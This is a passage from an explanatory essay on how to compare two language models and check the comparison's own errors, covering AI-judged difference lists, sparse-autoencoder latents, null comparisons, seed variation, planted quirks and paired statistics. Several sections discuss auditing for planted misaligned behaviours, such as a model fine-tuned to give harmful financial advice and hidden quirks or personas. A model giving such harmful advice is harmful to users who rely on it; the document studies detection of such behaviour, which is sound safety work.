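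A much larger set of test scenarios helps only to a degree. Anthropic describes a study with more than 300,000 generated scenarios, in which models from four developers often responded very differently. But every scenario forced a choice between competing principles, so the researchers had still decided in advance what kind of difference to look for. Automated auditors can choose their own questions, but they also miss some behaviours. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* reports that an Anthropic agent found seven of ten behaviours planted in models and had trouble with the subtler ones.

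### Asking an AI to list the differences

Another option is to compare two models' answers to the same ordinary requests without choosing a behaviour to look for. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. Both turn answers to 1,000 real user requests into statements such as "Model A uses more tables". They need only the models' answers, so they also work on commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot see.

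In the first method, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of answers and lists the differences. A program groups similar differences, and Gemini summarises each group in one sentence. The method assigns the behaviour to a model if at least 65% of the group's entries name that model, and otherwise discards the group. The second method passes the answers through a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and an SAE trained on it. The method selects the SAE latents that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's, and Gemini turns these into 40 statements.

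Kempf and colleagues checked the statements on 500 new requests. Gemini again judged which of two answers fitted a statement better, or whether neither did. It was not told which model the statement was supposed to describe. A statement's *frequency* is the share of requests for which Gemini chose one of the answers. Its *accuracy* is the share of those chosen answers that came from the model the statement was supposed to describe. The table shows some results.

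| Models compared | Statement about the second model | Method | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 and a version trained on risky financial advice | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | AI-written | 100% | 3.4% |
| The same | Gives harmful advice as a simple or overconfident solution | SAE | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| The same | Gives much shorter answers | AI-written | 94.2% | 82.6% |
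| Two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Organises information in tables | AI-written | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| The same | Uses more of the symbols that make up tables | SAE | 95.7% | 9.2% |
| The same | Uses clear headings and sections | AI-written | 70.0% | 87.4% |

The two measures need to stay separate. Earlier work had combined them into a single number, equivalent to

frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

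A behaviour that appears in 10% of cases and always identifies the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that the judge sees in every case but that identifies the right model only 55% of the time. The rarer behaviour is usually the more important finding for a safety audit. The harmful advice from the retrained Qwen model is an example of the rarer kind, and ranking by this single score would put it well below the use of headings.

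On average, the two methods did about equally well on accuracy and frequency. Other AI models rated how interesting the statements were on a five-point scale, and the averages were only 1.8 to 2.7. The methods differed mainly in how general their statements were. On a similar scale, the AI-written statements averaged between 3.8 and 4.3. The SAE-based ones averaged between 2.4 and 3.5 because the SAE often picked out particular words or symbols. Only the AI-written list included the fact that the retrained Qwen model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496. The SAE-based list was more explicit about the newer Gemini release's use of mathematical notation.

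Both methods missed a difference that researchers had put into a third pair of models by training a version of Gemma 2 9B to assume that the user is a woman. Both did correctly note that the retrained model gave shorter and less detailed answers. Kempf and colleagues then found that only 57 of the 1,000 requests were likely to reveal the assumption. Even on those 57, each model assumed a female user in fewer than 7% of answers, with no significant difference between them. The behaviour did appear when the researchers asked what to wear to a wedding.

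An open-ended comparison therefore also depends on a list, in this case of requests rather than behaviours. If a behaviour's trigger appears in 1 of every 5,000 requests, a sample of 1,000 has only an 18% chance of including it. Accuracy and frequency don't reveal such omissions because they describe only the listed statements.

### Whether the method invents differences

A system told to list differences may also produce some when there are none. Kempf and colleagues made three comparisons, all between models that really differed, so they did not measure how often differences are invented. Their design does allow a rough estimate for two identical models. The models' answers would still vary by chance, so Gemini would find something to list, and each entry would be equally likely to name either model. If the entries are independent, a group of 10 has a 34% chance of passing the 65% rule,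 a group of 20 has a 26% chance, and a group of 50 has a 3% chance.

The SAE-based method selects the largest differences in a sample, even if they are due to chance. For example, if 10,000 latents are each active on 10% of both models' answers and vary independently, the largest gap in a sample of 1,000 requests will be around 5 percentage points by chance. In both methods, the judge also checks the statements against the original answers, but this would not remove such findings, because the answers in that sample really do differ.

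The check on new requests is much more useful. For identical models, an invented statement should have an accuracy of about 50%. If the judge makes a choice on 100 requests, only about one in 40 invented statements would reach 60%. Rare behaviours are harder to check, because a frequency of 3.4% leaves only 17 choices, and about one in six invented statements would then reach 60%. The harmful-advice statement was right 17 times out of 17, which is extremely unlikely to happen by luck. The evidence is weaker for the comparison of the two Gemini releases, where the AI-written statements had an average accuracy of 63.4%, so some of them may be little better than guesses.

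Models that differ in one obvious way are a harder case than identical ones. If B's answers are much shorter than A's, the judge might consistently label short answers overconfident, and the statement "B is overconfident" would score well on new requests too. Using Gemini both to write the statements and to check them makes such a mistake more likely to go undetected. The judge was also inconsistent on subtle points. It once labeled advice containing the phrase "especially for women" as assuming a female reader, then labeled another answer with the same phrase neutral.

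Kempf and colleagues recommend checking important statements by hand and do not consider these methods ready to be used alone as a safety audit. Some statements are easy to check without a judge. For example, a simple text search of answers from the two Gemini releases found that the share containing tables rose from 0.7% in the older version to 13.9% in the newer one, and the share containing equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%.

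## How to design a comparison that reveals its own bias

A comparison of two models can produce false differences and miss real ones, and its results alone don't show how many of each. An evaluator can estimate how many are false by running the same instrument on models that do not differ, and how many are missed by running it on models with a known difference.

### Comparing a model with itself

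A *null comparison* applies the whole procedure to two models that don't differ in the property being measured, so any difference it finds is an error. The simplest version compares a model with itself, which can still show a difference because a language model's answers vary from one run to the next.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, used this kind of null comparison to check claims that models can improve by training on their own answers. One common measure counts the problems that the original model failed in every attempt (128 here) but the trained model solved at least once. When the researchers tested Qwen3-8B twice with no training in between, the model failed 25 competition problems in every attempt of the first test, then solved 7 of them in the second, which the measure would count as gains. Chance explains this. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has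 a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row, and after that still has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in the next 128 attempts.

All seven gains were single correct answers, so requiring two correct answers removed every false gain from that comparison. But the study tested the untrained model eleven separate times, which makes 110 ordered pairs. Across these pairs, the stricter rule still produced false gains on 5.8% of the unsolved problems, and on 13.6% in the worst pair. A single null run therefore gives only a noisy estimate.

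Xu and colleagues then pooled the eleven tests into one baseline of 1,408 attempts per problem and checked each problem for a significant improvement. Training on a stronger model's answers improved 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved. Three ways of training a model on its own answers improved two at most. By the original measure, self-trained models had gained 17% to 36% of the unsolved problems, but the untrained model had also gained 0% to 36%.

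If repeated runs already exist, a null can be built without new ones. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) looks for differences in how agents work when they solve about the same share of tasks. It splits each agent's runs into random halves, measures how much the halves differ, and uses that as the baseline for differences between agents. Each side of a null should contain as many runs as each side of the real comparison, because averages over fewer runs vary more. The random subtests that Zheng and Yang drew served a similar purpose for their low-DIF test.

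Calculating what chance would produce is riskier than measuring it. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) withdraws an argument from an earlier analysis that relied on such a calculation. Two training runs had changed the results on many of the same prompts, and the analysis took this overlap as evidence of a real effect. It assumed that chance was equally likely to change the result on any prompt. Suppose instead that 90 of 100 prompts always give the same result and the other 10 are coin tosses. Two retests of an unchanged model would each change about 5 results, with 2.5 in common on average. The equal-chances assumption predicts an overlap of only 0.25, so noise alone would look like strong evidence of a real effect.

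### Nulls that are too easy or too hard

Comparing a model with an exact copy of itself can be too easy a null test for instruments that read activations. For example, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama, which had none of the small, harmless variation that exists between real models. The test is more informative for a partitioned dictionary, which must either leave its reserved entries unused or fill them with something false.

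A harder null compares two models trained the same way from different random seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The three versions scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of training data or method they had measured, and larger than the ±3.4-point margin from the choice of questions. They calculate that reliably detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs per method, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

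Whether this variation counts as error depends on what is being compared. The three versions are different models, and anyone choosing among them should avoid the weakest, which left out the requested final answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. Someone comparing two training *methods*, however, has to treat the same variation as noise. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the number of problems lost for each one gained ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 across seeds of a single method, so one run could suggest overall improvement and another overall damage.

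A seed null, which compares two models that differ only in their training seed, tends to overstate an instrument's errors because some of the measured differences are real. Comparing a model with an exact copy of itself tends to understate them, so using both gives a range for the error.

Neither null reveals errors that arise only because the models differ. Xu and colleagues found that a fixed limit on answer length, combined with a change in writing style, made their most effective training method look the most destructive. Comparing an untrained model with itself would not have revealed this error, because the writing style doesn't change. Counting the cut-off answers for each model did reveal it.

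### Two dictionaries for the same model

SAEs need a null more than most instruments do. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on part of Llama 3 8B. When they changed only the seed, only 30% of the latents were shared across runs. Suppose an evaluator trains one SAE on model A and another on model B, and finds that 75% of the latents have no match. Two SAEs trained on the same model would have left 70% unmatched, so the 75% is little evidence that the models differ.

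Comparing only the most important latents makes the problem worse in some models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked latents by how much the model's predictions deteriorated when they removed each one. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Comparing GPT-2 with itself using only the top 50 would therefore produce about 47 false differences.

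Delisle and Tan trace this to a few extremely large activation values, which can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct that direction with one latent, or with several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel. Many such sets work equally well, so each run produces a different one. Removing one latent from a set disrupts the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so these latents rank at the top.

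The effect depends on the model, so each model in a comparison needs its own null. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where the dominant direction is weaker, 87% and 92% of the top 50 latents had a match. Removing the dominant direction before training the SAE raised the share of matched top latents to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models, but the share across whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%.

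Runs can agree with each other and still be wrong, because an instrument with a consistent flaw will repeat its mistakes. An L1 penalty caused the false entries in the Gemma crosscoder, and BatchTopK removed nearly all of them. Yet when SAEs for GPT-2 were trained with an L1 penalty, all of the top 50 latents recurred in another run, compared with only 17.5% for BatchTopK SAEs.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that two SAEs have learned similar latents either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well, but only 2% of its latents closely matched those of the larger run. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. Training model A's SAE on more text than model B's could therefore create differences that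 reconstruction scores would not reveal.

All these percentages depend on what counts as a match, so the null and the real comparison need the same criterion. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents with the same direction may never be active together, and that two with unrelated directions may always be. Shuffling the matches can show whether the criterion is too lenient. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) passed a matched pair only if removing either latent changed a vision model's output in nearly the same way. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model and layer, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches.

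### Planting a known difference

To find out what an instrument misses, evaluators plant a known difference in one model and check whether the instrument detects it. A null comparison can't show this because it contains no difference to detect. To test an AI judge, evaluators can insert the same mistakes into correct answers from both models and count how many the judge catches for each. This complements calibrating the judge separately for each model. To test a search for contamination, they can add benchmark questions to a model's training data. *CleanScore* (2026) did this with questions from GSM8K and repeated the training with three more seeds per model. The extra runs slightly widened the uncertainty of its estimate because they revealed variation that a single run could not show.

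In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) planted 36 personas in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by adding an instruction to its prompt. An AI system then compared the answers with those of the unmodified model, proposed differences, and tested each proposal on new prompts. It identified the persona at least once in 100% of runs, but in only 65% of the groups of prompts. Both rates would probably be lower for natural differences, since an instruction in every prompt can affect every answer, while a natural difference may appear only on rare requests.

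Training the difference into the model seems more realistic, but it can leave clues. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models trained on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking. The average change in activations over the first few tokens of unrelated web text was enough to reveal the topic. In a model trained to love cats, the change pointed to words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An AI investigator with these clues identified the general aim of the training more than twice as often as one that could only question the models. An instrument might therefore detect a planted difference through the traces of narrow training, which a natural difference might not have.

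Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the planting method matters. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often across methods. They also trained fresh models on the first models' answers to pass on the quirks, which is called *distillation*. An *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models and 16.3% in the distilled ones. Similar behaviour could be easy or hard to find depending on how the model had acquired it.

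Mixing unrelated text into the training data does not dependably make planted differences realistic. It mostly removed the traces in the earlier study, but in eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, it made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. The results may differ because mixing can also weaken the planted behaviour, and the later study held the strength of that behaviour roughly constant.

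Szablewski and colleagues' most realistic method added the quirk to a model's ordinary training data, and those quirks were often among the hardest to find. Tests that use standard planted differences therefore probably overstate an instrument's sensitivity. They could also understate it, because two separately developed models may differ far more broadly than in a single quirk, such as a preference for Italian food. The researchers recommend testing on models built in several ways, and the resulting range of detection rates is more informative than any single rate. Their evidence comes from models with about a billion parameters.

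### From 37 reported features to about 48 real ones

Together, the two checks give an estimate for the earlier example with 1,000 features, where model B has 50 of its own but the evaluator knows only that the instrument reports 37.

For the null, the evaluator runs the instrument on two models that share all 1,000 features. It finds 900 of them and wrongly labels 2% of those as distinctive, which makes 18 false distinctives. In a separate test, it finds 40% of planted features. The estimate is

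(37 − 18) / 0.40 = 47.5

or about 48 real differences, close to the true 50. It is slightly low because the null had 1,000 shared features to mislabel and the real comparison had only 950. If the evaluator knows the total number of features *N*, a more exact version is

D = (R − fN) / (t − f)

where *R* is the number reported, *f* the rate of false distinctives in the null and *t* the share of planted features found. This gives 19 / (0.40 − 0.018), or 49.7. It is the Rogan–Gladen correction for AI judges in another form, with *t* as the sensitivity and 1 − *f* as the specificity.

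The calculation assumes that the instrument reports false differences at the same rate in the null comparison as in the real one. If the evaluator had used an exact copy for the null and it had produced no false differences, the estimate would have been 93. The calculation also assumes that natural differences are as easy to find as planted ones. If the detection rate fell to 16% for natural differences, a drop similar to the one between original and distilled quirks, 19 real entries would imply about 119 real differences. Finally, the calculation assumes that each real difference appears as one entry, so an instrument that splits one concept into three latents would inflate the count.

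Even if all of this holds, chance adds more uncertainty. If errors on different features are independent, repeating both the comparison and the null would give estimates between about 14 and 81 in 95% of cases. The 40% is also an estimate. If it comes from finding 20 of 50 planted features, the true rate could plausibly be from 26% to 54%, which alone would change the answer to between 73 and 35. More null runs and more planted features narrow these ranges.

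The correction doesn't identify which of the 37 entries are real. Keeping only entries that recur in a second training run of the instrument would remove some false entries, but also some real ones. For example, the Llama latent for American superiority had a clear effect on that model's answers, but appeared in only two of three runs by Jiralerspong and Bricken.

### Exchanging the models' roles

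When one of the compared models helped to make the instrument, evaluators can repeat the comparison with the other model in that role. The exchange of harnesses between two models was an example. Writing *h* for the advantage each model has with its own instrument,

A's lead with A's instrument = true lead + h_A  
A's lead with B's instrument = true lead − h_B

The two results differ by the sum of the two advantages, h_A + h_B, so a large difference shows that the choice of instrument matters. The midpoint of the results equals the true lead only if h_A and h_B are equal. A bias common to both instruments, such as two judges' preference for long answers, shifts both results in the same direction, so the difference between them doesn't reveal it.

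When benchmarks are filtered to the questions one model failed, the midpoint between the results of the two filtered tests can be wrong even if the designer treats both models identically. Suppose A answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and B answers 500, and their mistakes are unrelated. On the questions A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, so A's lead is −50 points. On the questions B failed, A scores 60% and B scores 0%, so A's lead is +60 points. The midpoint of +5 has the right sign but is only half of A's true lead of 10 points.

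A better filter for these two models keeps every question that *at least one* of them failed. It removes the 300 questions that both answered correctly. On the remaining 700, A gets 300 right and B gets 200, so A leads by 100 questions, as on the full test. The filtered test could still be unfair to a third model.

Changing the judge can change the conclusion of a comparison. In *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, two training runs showed the same improvement under a stronger judge but different improvements under a weaker one. If only one judge's scores show a difference, the evaluator needs to check both judges against answers with known grades to decide which judge to trust.

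For dictionaries, the exchange means applying A's SAE to both models and then B's SAE to both. Translations between models also need testing both ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic and translated it through their dictionary's shared latents, and it made Qwen sycophantic in a strikingly similar way. They had found the direction without using the dictionary, so this is good evidence that the translation works from Llama to Qwen. Translating a direction from Qwen to Llama would test whether it works equally well in reverse, which matters whenever researchers count a failed translation as a difference between the models.

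### Pairing the answers

*Paired analysis* is the question-by-question comparison that Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommended in 2024. Only the questions on which the models get different marks affect the lead. If A alone is marked correct on *b* of *N* questions and B alone on *c*, then

A's lead = (b − c) / N  
standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / N) / N

Suppose the marks on 1,000 questions are as follows:

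| | B marked correct | B marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A marked correct | 620 | 80 |
| A marked wrong | 50 | 250 |

Model A scores 70% and model B scores 67%. The standard error of the 3-point lead is 1.1 points, so the lead is statistically significant. Treating the scores as separate samples would give a standard error of 2.1 points, and the lead would not be significant.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, asks whether a benchmark has enough questions to detect a gap of the reported size 80% of the time. That requires about

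(2.8 × s / lead)²

questions, where *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between the two models' marks on a question. The example needs about 1,130 questions with pairing and 3,760 without, so even a significant result can come from a test that is slightly too small. On public leaderboards, Kotawala found that pairing typically cut the required number by a factor of 2.15. Even so, 11 of 40 comparisons on one leaderboard fell short, as did 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbours in the MMLU-Pro top ten. The 4 rose to 6 after an adjustment for the similarity of questions within a subject.

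Pairing does not remove unequal bias. Suppose both models in the example actually answered 700 questions correctly, but the grading program marked 30 of B's correct answers wrong because of their format. All 30 were on questions that A also answered correctly. Without this error, *b* and *c* would both have been 50. The whole 3-point lead comes from the grading error, and pairing has made it statistically significant.

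Pairing does narrow down which answers to check, however. Reading B's answers to the 80 questions on which only A was marked correct would uncover all 30 errors, so nobody would need to check the other 920 questions.

### What to report and what it costs

Xu and colleagues report what their checks cost on an 8-billion-parameter model. Repeatedly testing the untrained model, with many answers per problem, cost $27, and training with at least three seeds cost $282. Reusing earlier tests as nulls and counting cut-off answers cost nothing, because the records already existed. An apparent 10-point loss of safety disappeared in a larger refusal test, which cost $2. The checks would cost more on larger models, but they require little beyond what a careful study already does.

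| Check | What to report | What it can't detect | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model twice | Differences found in each of several runs | Missed differences, and errors caused by a difference in style | None if repeated runs exist |
| Two or more training seeds | Range of scores, or number of differences | The same, and it may count real differences as errors | One training run per seed |
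| Planted differences | Share found with each planting method | Misses among differences unlike the planted ones | A prompt, or a training run for each difference |
| Exchanged roles | Both results, not only the midpoint | Bias common to both versions | About twice the testing, and a second filter, harness or dictionary |
| Paired analysis | Questions that only A or only B got right, and the standard error | Unequal bias | None, but it needs results for each question |
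| Count of failed measurements | Cut-off, unreadable and refused answers for each model | Wrong grades on complete answers | None if the evaluator keeps the answers |

An evaluator who can do only one more run should choose it based on the first result. If the first run found many differences, the evaluator should run a null comparison, where no real difference exists, because half of the reported differences may be false; if it found none, the evaluator should plant a known difference and check whether the instrument detects it, since the instrument may be unable to find anything.
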